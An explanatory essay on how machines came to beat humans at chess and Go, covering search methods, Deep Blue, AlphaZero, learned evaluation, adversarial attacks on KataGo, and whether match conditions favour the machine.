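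Public victories also helped chess researchers when funders cut back on AI in the 1970s, after a highly critical British report, because the researchers could still point to a program that had beaten stronger opponents than the previous year's had. But Ensmenger writes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared", and concludes that all this work yielded little theory about human thought or computation.

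*At the dawn of research in artificial intelligence and structured programming* (2025), the abstract of a talk on Kronrod's institute, gives a different reason for choosing a game, which is that the mathematicians there wanted to compare the skill of programmers in different countries. This suggests that competition was part of the scientific project rather than something that corrupted it. The fruit-fly slogan and the races also came out of the same department in the same decade.

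McCarthy also blamed funders. In the 1970s he explained to a manager at DARPA, the American military's research agency, how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. McCarthy suspected that big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

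### The case for chess as a research problem

Critics such as Ensmenger can show that researchers dropped selective programs, but nobody knows what they would have discovered by keeping them. McCarthy himself conceded that examining every move made programs stronger, because early selective programs sometimes threw out good moves. Another twenty years of work might or might not have produced a theory of how to select moves.

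Computer science also gained more from the races than McCarthy's joke allows. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan grants that the goal was specialized, but says that the advances ranged from search methods to massively parallel computing, in which many processors share one problem. That is closer to what Shannon wanted. He admitted that a chess machine might have no practical importance, but hoped it would be a "wedge" for opening up other problems, including telephone routing, circuit design, translation and logical deduction. Chess research helped with some of these more than others. Modern translation systems, for example, learned from huge amounts of text and owe little to chess programs.

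Some researchers did use chess to study intelligence, as geneticists use fruit flies to study heredity. In the 1960s Barbara Liskov, then a student of McCarthy's, studied how chess books teach certain endgames. She found that they teach the reader to tell whether one position is better than another, rather than giving a procedure to follow. Her program played these endgames by looking for moves that led to a better position whatever the opponent did. McCarthy thought that such comparisons were an important part of human intelligence, and that AI would need them.

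Psychologists also learned a good deal about how people play chess. Berliner recalled experiments in which players could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for only two seconds. Their mistakes followed a pattern. For example, a player might put a bishop on the wrong square but the right diagonal, where it served the same purpose. This suggests that players remember what the pieces are doing as well as where they stand, which match results could not have shown.

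The best argument for chess may be that it tested the unstated premise that a machine needs general intelligence to play like a champion. In 1950 nobody could have known by reflection alone whether this was true. Shannon thought that the brute-force approach would make a weak player, and Hofstadter still expected in 1979 that a champion program would need much more than skill at chess. Their view was reasonable, and it took decades of building and playing chess programs to show that it was wrong. That was a discovery about both chess and intelligence, though not the one Newell, Shaw and Simon had hoped for.

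Computer chess kept developing after brute-force search succeeded. Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that researchers had gone on to use fruit flies to study wild populations, but that computer chess had no similar second use. Looking back after Simon's death in 2001, Berliner had been just as pessimistic. He knew of a backgammon program that had become a top player by playing millions of games against itself, but he thought this would be much harder in chess, and he doubted anyone would try because brute force had succeeded. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

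## How do machines beat the best human players, and does the method matter?

Deep Blue and AlphaZero share a design in which one part looks ahead through possible moves and another scores the resulting positions. Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020) traces this design to a paper Turing published in the early 1950s. The two programs differ most in where the scores come from. People wrote Deep Blue's rules for scoring positions, while AlphaZero learned to score them by playing against itself.

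The method matters because people who dismiss chess as evidence of intelligence usually object to how machines play it. They say that a machine checks millions of moves instead of thinking.

### Searching a tree of moves

Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with a plus sign meaning White is ahead.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's other reply | Worth to White |
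|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +9 | −2 |

If White plays B hoping for the +9, Black will choose the reply that leads to −2. After A, White gets at least +1, so White should play A. Programmers call this rule minimax because White picks the maximum score and Black the minimum. In a deeper tree, the program scores the positions at the far end and works backwards, alternating between maximum and minimum at each step.

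Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Once the program has found that A is worth +1 and that Black can answer B with −2, it can ignore Black's other reply to B and every position that would follow from it. Whether that reply leads to +9 or −9, B can't be worth more than −2, so it can't beat A.

The saving can be enormous. With 35 legal moves in each position and a search of eight half-moves (four by each side), plain minimax has to score 35^8 end positions, or about 2.25 trillion. For b moves per position and an even depth d, the fewest that alpha-beta can get away with is

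2 × b^(d/2) − 1

which here comes to 3,001,249, or about 3 million. The exponent is halved because one good reply is enough to reject a move, whereas the program has to check every reply before it can trust one.

A program saves this much only if it examines the best move first in every position. If it always examines the worst move first, it saves nothing. The best move isn't known before the search, so engines use guesses to order the moves. For example, they try captures early, along with moves that have just refuted a similar line of play.

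Scoring a position in the middle of an exchange is also risky. If the search stops just after a queen takes a pawn, the program counts an extra pawn and misses the recapture that wins the queen. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Stockfish of 2016 handled this by playing out captures and checks before scoring a position. It also skipped some lines without proving them irrelevant. If a side would still be doing very well after passing its turn, which chess doesn't allow, the engine assumed that a real move would be at least as good and looked no further. This usually works, but it fails in the rare positions where every legal move is worse than passing.

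### Deep Blue

Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each containing 16 special chess chips, 480 in all. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory have searched about a billion a second, but chips that share one search spend time waiting and repeating each other's work. The designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, give the most commonly quoted average, 200 million a second. In their later paper, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu put the average for longer searches in the 1997 match at 126 million. At that speed, scoring 2.25 trillion positions would take about five hours, and scoring 3 million would take a fortieth of a second.

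Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, calls speed "secondary", though still important. According to the slides, Deep Blue's designers wanted the chip to judge positions using every term found in chess books, plus extra terms for every known weakness of computer players. The finished evaluation recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin advised on it.

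Some evidence suggests that they were right about speed. The 1996 machine already searched 100 million positions a second when it lost to Kasparov. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, reports that IBM then made it possible to adjust the evaluation between games. But the 1997 machine was also faster, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A post in the *Computer Chess Club Archives* describes a better test, summarising a talk apparently given by Hsu. He had slowed a single chip to between a fifth and a tenth of its speed, and it still beat commercial programs 10–0. This is a second-hand report of a few games, but it fits what the designers wrote elsewhere.

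Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in their 1997 match. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a mistake in the opening and lost in 19 moves. Two wins to one is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player at the time, but later engines have left no doubt that machines can beat the best human players.

One incident from the match shows the risk of judging a machine's thinking by its moves. In the first game, Deep Blue made a move so odd that Kasparov suspected human interference. The only other explanation he could see was a flash of creative thinking, and the worry stayed with him for the rest of the match. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* recounts how Campbell explained years later that the move came from a bug. The program had failed to settle on a best move, and a safeguard made it pick one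 at random.

### Learning from self-play

Berliner had in mind TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s. It used a small neural network to estimate who would win. After each move, the program adjusted the network to bring its previous estimate closer to its new one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result in place of a new estimate. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players this way while looking only a few half-moves ahead, although Tesauro also gave the strongest versions some hand-made features.

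Machines took much longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. Go has far more legal moves, and nobody knew how to write a good scoring rule for it. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of trying to cover every line. Plaat, like everyone in his field, had learned that a program must try every move because a harmless-looking one may lead to a deep attack. The new method deliberately left moves out, and it worked much better in Go.

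DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. A policy network suggested moves to consider, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Experts had thought this was at least ten years away.

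AlphaZero dropped the human games and merged the two networks into one. To choose a move it simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step in a line, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that played this move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability the network assigns to the move before any search. N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is the number of those that chose this move, and c sets how much the search explores less-tried moves.

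Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has an average of 0.30 and a P of 0.6, and the program has tried it 80 times. Its total is 0.30 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.37. Move B has an average of 0.25 and a P of 0.3, but the program has tried it 4 times, so its total is 0.25 + 0.3 × 10/5, or 0.85. The next simulation tries B. If B keeps scoring poorly, its total falls and the search goes back to A. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

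Training uses the search to improve the network. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself, and the result z is +1, 0 or −1. For each position in the game, the training program then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings. In the first part, v is the result that the network predicted. If it predicted +0.5 and the player lost, the error is (−1.5)², or 2.25. The second part compares p, the network's first-glance probabilities, with π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The search usually picks better moves than the network does at first glance, so the network learns to guess what the search would have found. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves still.

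AlphaZero's network began with random settings and was given only the rules of chess. It first outplayed Stockfish after four hours of training, which took about nine hours in total. That speed depended on the 5,000 specialised chips DeepMind used to generate the games. One such chip would have needed about five years. AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, and a person playing one game an hour without sleep would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

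In its first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, people criticised the conditions, including the fixed minute for each move and the limit of one gigabyte of memory for Stockfish to store positions it had already analysed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* describes a match of 1,000 games, with three hours a game and Stockfish running on as many processor cores as it had in the computer championship. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored about 57% of the points, compared with 64% in the first match, so its lead was smaller under fairer conditions but still clear.

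AlphaZero also beat Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), and an earlier DeepMind program at Go. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) call the program "a single system", but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The learning method was general, at least among board games. The network trained for chess couldn't have played a legal game of Go, so it was as narrow as Deep Blue.

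Since then the two traditions have largely merged. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes the two leading approaches: Stockfish 17 still uses alpha-beta search, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers train on their own computers, follows AlphaZero. But Stockfish now scores positions with a neural network too. The network is small and designed so that the engine recalculates only the part each move affects, which keeps the engine fast enough to search millions of positions a second.

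### Strong chess without search

If a network judges positions well enough, a program might not need to look ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave them about 15 billion examples, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years to produce. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

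Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299. The researchers suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people resign lost games that a program would play on. People and programs also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

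The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. In an overwhelming position, many moves have an estimated chance of winning of nearly 100%, and the network keeps no record of which way of winning it was following a move ago. It could switch between different ways of winning until it drew or even lost. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all looked winning, so the program relied on search to finish some of its games.

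Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that shows how much search adds. The ratings below come from that tournament and can be compared only with one another.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds a move | not tested | 2935 |

Search raised the Elo ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points, even though they ran only 400 simulations a move. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% against them. Learned judgement alone can produce very strong chess, but the best chess still comes from combining it with search.

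"Without search" also needs qualifying, because the network learned from estimates that Stockfish had produced through an enormous amount of search. A network may even look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs that one of Leela's networks represents moves from later in its predicted line of play, although nobody programmed it to do so.

### Is this brute force rather than thought?

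Chess programs are more selective than a pure brute-force search, which tries every possibility. Alpha-beta discards nearly all of the tree of possible moves, and Deep Blue relied on thousands of pieces of chess knowledge to score the rest. Distillations explains brute force with the example of a four-digit passcode. A person guessing a neighbour's code might start with a year of birth, but a computer can try 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on.

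Still, the description is partly right. According to DeepMind, a grandmaster examines hundreds of moves before a decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands of positions, and a traditional engine tens of millions. Much of Deep Blue's judgement also came from people, so one could reasonably say that in 1997 Kasparov lost to a team of engineers and a grandmaster using a very fast machine.

AlphaZero makes it harder to say that machines win by brute force alone. Nobody told it what a good position looks like. In the 2018 match it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. Kasparov, in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, said that it came closer to the selective, human-like play that Shannon and Turing had hoped for. Ruoss and colleagues' network searches even less, considering only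 the 30 or so legal moves available, fewer than a grandmaster does.

AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, but it didn't necessarily do less calculation, because running its large neural network on each position took far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's scoring rules. Most of its computation also took place before the match, over 44 million training games. Human players learn from a tiny fraction of that number. The objection that machines need vastly more experience or calculation than people to reach the same skill therefore applies to AlphaZero as well as to Deep Blue. AlphaZero's wins do show, however, that machines can win without replacing judgement with search.

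The philosopher John Searle had argued since 1980 that a program doesn't understand anything just because it gives the right answers, and in 1999, in a review of a book by Ray Kurzweil, he applied this argument to Deep Blue. He imagined a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room. People pass him symbols that describe positions on a chessboard. He looks up each one in a rule book and passes back the symbols listed there. If the book is good enough he will win, but he has no idea that he is playing chess. Searle thought that Deep Blue was in the same situation, and that only the people who built and used it gave its symbols any meaning.

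Searle's argument applies whether or not a program uses brute force, though people often confuse it with an objection to brute force. The rule book could contain AlphaZero's network instead of Deep Blue's search, and the man would understand just as little. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand chess even if he doesn't. Searle rejected this. Even if he was right, the room still beats the champion, so his argument could show that winning at chess isn't evidence of understanding, but not that people are still better at chess.

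Drew McDermott, the computer scientist who had underestimated Deep Blue, answered the critics within days of the 1997 match. Saying that Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess, he wrote, is like saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He also pointed out that a brain consists of billions of neurons doing tiny operations, none of which is intelligent. If a process can't be intelligent because its steps are simple, then the brain isn't intelligent either. McDermott claimed only that Deep Blue was a little bit intelligent about one very narrow subject.

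Hofstadter had used the same image a year earlier to argue almost the opposite, that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, just as a plane can fly without flapping. They agreed about planes and about what Deep Blue did. Their disagreement, which chess can't settle, was over whether "thinking" describes a result, like "flying", or one way of achieving it, like "flapping".

McDermott's point about neurons is the stronger of his two. It shows that we can't rule out intelligence just by describing the machinery, though it doesn't show that Deep Blue was intelligent. Anyone who objects to the method has to identify what is missing, such as flexibility or the ability to apply knowledge of chess to something else, both of which Deep Blue and AlphaZero lacked.

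### Can people learn what AlphaZero learned?

If AlphaZero's strength came only from how much it calculates, people would have little to learn from it, because nobody can examine 60,000 positions a second. If its play also reflects better ideas about chess, people might be able to learn some of them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. They first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero. The network produces a long list of internal numbers when it processes a position, and they searched those numbers for patterns that went with its choice of one plan over another. They kept the patterns that appeared to be absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples, then chose positions to illustrate each one.

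The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's move in each, along with some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

In one of the positions, most players would put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further to attack a knight, waits for a pawn to drive it away and then retreats to the natural square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one line, that lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces, which many players would never consider enough. The grandmaster had put the bishop on the natural square at once, and afterwards called AlphaZero's move clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

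All four grandmasters improved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. At each stage, each player saw four positions for each of three or four concepts, so each score comes from only 12 or 16 positions. The fourth grandmaster's gain was one extra correct answer. Together, the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. That is a substantial gain, but the study had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The later positions may have been easier, or the players may have realised that the expected move would be strange. The study also counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. On one concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a similar position afterwards.

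Still, the players' comments suggest that they had learned something about chess. They could explain what AlphaZero's moves were for and described some of the ideas as new or unnatural. This counts against the view that a learned evaluation is just fast calculation. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero's way of judging positions is special, because people had already learned a lot from older engines.

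Fortresses provide more evidence of good judgement in learned networks. A fortress is a position in which one side has fewer pieces but the other can't break through. Engines that search often misjudge fortresses because the stronger side still has its extra pieces at the end of every line they search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper from the Leela team, gives an example in which the team's network finds the only move that holds the draw and correctly scores the position as drawn. This is a single example chosen by the team, but a person would say that finding the move takes understanding rather than calculation.

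Impressions of style are less reliable than the teaching study, which tested whether another player could use something in AlphaZero's play. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of AlphaZero's games, saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose". Until AlphaGo's 37th move in their second game, Lee Sedol had thought of it as a machine that calculated probabilities. Afterwards he said, "Surely AlphaGo is creative." Both men are experts, but so was Kasparov, and the move that unsettled him in 1997 was random.

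### From games to proofs

DeepMind hoped from the start to use these methods outside games. In 2022 it introduced AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. DeepMind turned this search into a single-player game in which each move adds a multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices using 47 multiplications, while the best known method had needed 49. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where all that matters about a number is whether it is odd or even.

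In 2024, AlphaProof applied the approach to mathematical proof. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each problem in a huge collection and learned from every proof the checker accepted. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and a separate program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

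The programs worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems that reached gold-medal scores a year later were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. Companies now train such models partly by having them attempt problems whose answers a computer can check. In this training, as in AlphaZero's, the model learns from its own attempts, but there is usually no opponent and often no tree search.

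Not all of DeepMind's scientific successes came from its work on games. When it announced AlphaZero's results in 2018, it also mentioned AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned mostly from protein structures that scientists had already measured, and it didn't play against itself.

AlphaTensor and AlphaProof adapted AlphaZero's method to problems with no opponent. Like AlphaZero, they use a network to suggest promising steps, a search to try them out, and a way for a computer to check the result quickly and reliably. The rules of chess provide this check, and the proof assistant Lean provides one for mathematics. Such a check is much harder to find in medicine or politics, where a single attempt can take years and people may still disagree about whether it worked.

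## Does superhuman play survive a change of conditions?

The best Go programs are a good test of this because nobody doubts their strength in ordinary games. KataGo, the strongest publicly available one, learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it.

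### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. Unlike in self-play, where both sides improve, KataGo stayed fixed and the adversary learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network rather than its own to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights.

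The adversary began with random settings and would have lost almost every game to the finished KataGo, so the researchers first had it play an early version saved during KataGo's training. Whenever it was winning often enough, they had it play a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first weakness the adversary found depended on the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary learned to get KataGo to pass while there were still adversary stones scattered through KataGo's territory. The scoring rules for computer games gave KataGo nothing for that territory until it had removed the stones, so the adversary then passed too and won on the count. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

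They then repeated the training against the patched program, and this time the new adversary exploited a weakness in the play itself. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

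The adversarial program won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The program still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

### Beaten by a player that novices can beat

The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it convincingly. According to *Human games*, the team's page of game records, the match was an imperfect test because the adversary predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. But other novices also beat it when the team put it on a public Go server for a month.

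The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this circle. By the formula used for chess, a 97% score against KataGo puts the adversary about 600 points above it. That would make the adversary the best Go player in the world, except for the novices who beat it, who would be rated even higher. A single rating predicts results well only when the players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones.

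David Wu, who wrote KataGo, has suggested an explanation. To judge whether a group is in danger, a player needs to know how many empty points are next to it. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may add up those empty points along a chain of stones. That works if the chain has ends, but in a ring the network can count the same points repeatedly, which makes the group look much safer than it is. Large rings in danger are so rare in normal games that self-play would hardly ever correct the mistake.

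Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to do the same thing without a computer's help. *Adversarial Policies* calls him a Go expert, while the research group's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), calls him an amateur. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat Leela Zero, a different program, too, and other people have used the trick against several more.

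Pelrine had no help during his games against KataGo, and he used a plan that a person can understand. A computer found the weakness he exploited, so one could object that he didn't win on his own, but chess professionals also prepare with engines, and their wins still count.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings in them. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after the researchers trained it further against the improved KataGo.

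*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested adversaries against later versions of KataGo. In each row below, the adversary had trained against the version listed or, for the 2022 version, a patched copy of it.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
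| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The training on rings helped, since no later adversary did as well as the first, but it didn't remove the weakness. Another adversary used a trick unrelated to rings to win 91% of games against the December 2023 version at a lower search setting. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a situation where the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing.

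Tseng and colleagues also tried an arms race, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo then nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, which it hadn't trained against, won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 version, which had no defensive training, beat the newly trained one in 66% of their games.

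Their remaining idea was to use a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. This might avoid the problem if Wu is right that it comes from a network passing information only between neighbours. They trained a transformer to play Go at about the level of the top humans, and an adversary that made rings beat it in 78% of games. This result is evidence against the neighbour-to-neighbour design being the only cause. It is weaker evidence that such attacks need little computation, since the adversary had used more than four times as much as the transformer. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that far fewer attacks succeeded against a mixture of the two designs, though Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable.

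The AAAI conference published the study of defences in 2025, but the newest network in it dates from May 2024. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a later one, so it is unclear whether the KataGo of 2026 can still be beaten with rings. KataGo's record gives little reason to assume that this weakness has been fixed.

### A champion with two extra stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones.

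The conditions favoured Shin in other ways. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), he had five hours a game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he thought. Still, Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says that KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, which is more than enough for superhuman play.

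In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Even after winning the match, Shin wouldn't claim that he could consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He had practised with that handicap against a program of similar strength and at first lost every game. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that human players had improved too, and that without ten years of learning from AI they would have struggled even with three stones.

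Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports Shin's view that players could lure the AI into mistakes in AlphaGo's day but now have to meet it with skill. The KataGo attacks show that this isn't generally true, but it describes how he played, and the match reports mention no rings. An amateur who knew the trick could give the 2022 program nine stones and win, while the best player in the world, playing ordinary Go against a later version, needed a two-stone handicap. Either match could be headlined "human beats KataGo", but only Shin's measures how good people are at Go compared with the machine.

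### Superhuman on average or never outperformed

KataGo is superhuman by average results. It will beat the best humans nearly every time if they play on even terms and the humans play their normal game.

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) proposes a much stricter test for a superhuman AGI. Across a class of two-player games, the machine must outperform a representative human in at least one game, the human must not outperform the machine in any, and experts must never judge the machine's play to be below average. A player outperforms an opponent if it has a higher expected score however many times the two play, with the players swapping sides.

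Ismail wrote before the attacks became public and doesn't discuss KataGo. But if we apply the requirement that a machine not be outperformed to Go alone, the KataGo of 2022 fails it, because Pelrine could beat it repeatedly. This holds even if Pelrine isn't a representative human, because Ismail's human is an idealised player who acts rationally and, in his main argument, can read the machine's program, which Pelrine couldn't do.

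Ismail proves that no machine can pass his test under those conditions. His example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but whoever stops gets the better share. People usually continue for a while, so a machine that stops immediately earns less than they do, and experts would call its play below average. If the machine often continues, a human who has read its program can stop just before it would stop and earn more. The proof also assumes that the machine can't predict the human in return.

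Nothing can pass the strict test in games like this one, where both players can gain by continuing, so the test isn't much use for sorting machines there. In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so a perfect player that took each colour equally often could never be outperformed, even by someone who had read its program. That makes the strict test a fair ideal for Go, and KataGo falls short of it.

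Tseng and colleagues propose an intermediate test, which they call human robustness. An imagined observer who knows everything can pause the game and let a person of ordinary skill make some of the machine's moves. If the person would consistently and deliberately do much better than the machine, the machine isn't human-robust. KataGo fails this test badly because the ring it builds has a weak group of the adversary's trapped inside, which an amateur would capture before losing the ring.

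Someone choosing a program to analyse their games should care about average results, and KataGo is still excellent for learning. The strict test is for cases where somebody could profit from making the machine fail, as with an automated trading system. But nobody can be sure a machine has passed it. People used KataGo for about three years before anyone found these attacks, and until then it would have seemed to pass.

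In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, says that his team has started using the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu says that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. Both descriptions are accurate, and both allow for losses like KataGo's to Pelrine.

### Human champions have weaknesses too

An obvious reply is that this is unfair to the machine. Chess and Go players do study particular opponents to find openings those opponents handle badly, but nobody has ever been able to freeze a copy of Shin, play millions of games against it and keep whatever works. If someone could, they might well find a strange strategy that beats him every time, in which case he would fail Ismail's test too.

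This point has some merit. Researchers have probed the machine exhaustively, and nobody can probe people in that way, so the attacks don't show that human players have no blind spots.

But the known weaknesses of human champions look different from KataGo's. A champion might score badly in one opening against another strong player, while KataGo loses to a strategy that can't beat a novice. People also learn during a match. Tseng and colleagues point out that the defence against rings is easy to explain to a novice, who would then recognise a ring of a slightly different shape. KataGo trained on many examples of rings and still lost to new shapes. A frozen copy of Shin couldn't learn either, but the real Shin changed his plan after losing the first game.

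### When the rules change to suit the machine

The conditions of a match can also help the machine. In April 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2, by two games to none. Dota 2 is played between two teams of five, who normally chose from more than 100 characters, called heroes, with different abilities. This match allowed only 17 heroes. The rules also banned some items that let a player control several units at once.

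Fewer heroes means far fewer combinations to learn, and knowing how they interact is a large part of a professional's skill. OG lost fairly under the agreed rules, so OpenAI Five had beaten the best humans at a restricted version of Dota 2. It might have beaten them at the full game with more training, but it never did. When OpenAI opened the program to the public for a few days, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. The 42 games it lost are interesting because people could finally practise against it.

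Similar questions arose about DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a game where players gather resources and command armies in real time. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to none each. AlphaStar could see everything visible to its side at once, while people see only the part of the map their camera is pointing at. It made fewer actions a minute on average than professionals do, but in battles it could act in very fast and precise bursts. The professionals also faced a different version of the program in each game, so what they learned from one game helped them little in the next.

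The following month, Komincz beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. One can't attribute the loss to the camera alone, because that version had trained for less time and Komincz had already played the program several times. He also found a weakness during the game. AlphaStar brought its whole army back whenever he threatened its base with a few units in a transport.

DeepMind then accepted stricter limits. The version it described in *Nature* in late 2019 used a camera, could make at most 22 actions in five seconds, and played on the public server under anonymous accounts. It ranked above 99.8% of active players. That is a very strong result but not a superhuman one, because the remaining 0.2% includes the best players in the world. Wünsch said its control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman.

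### Which humans?

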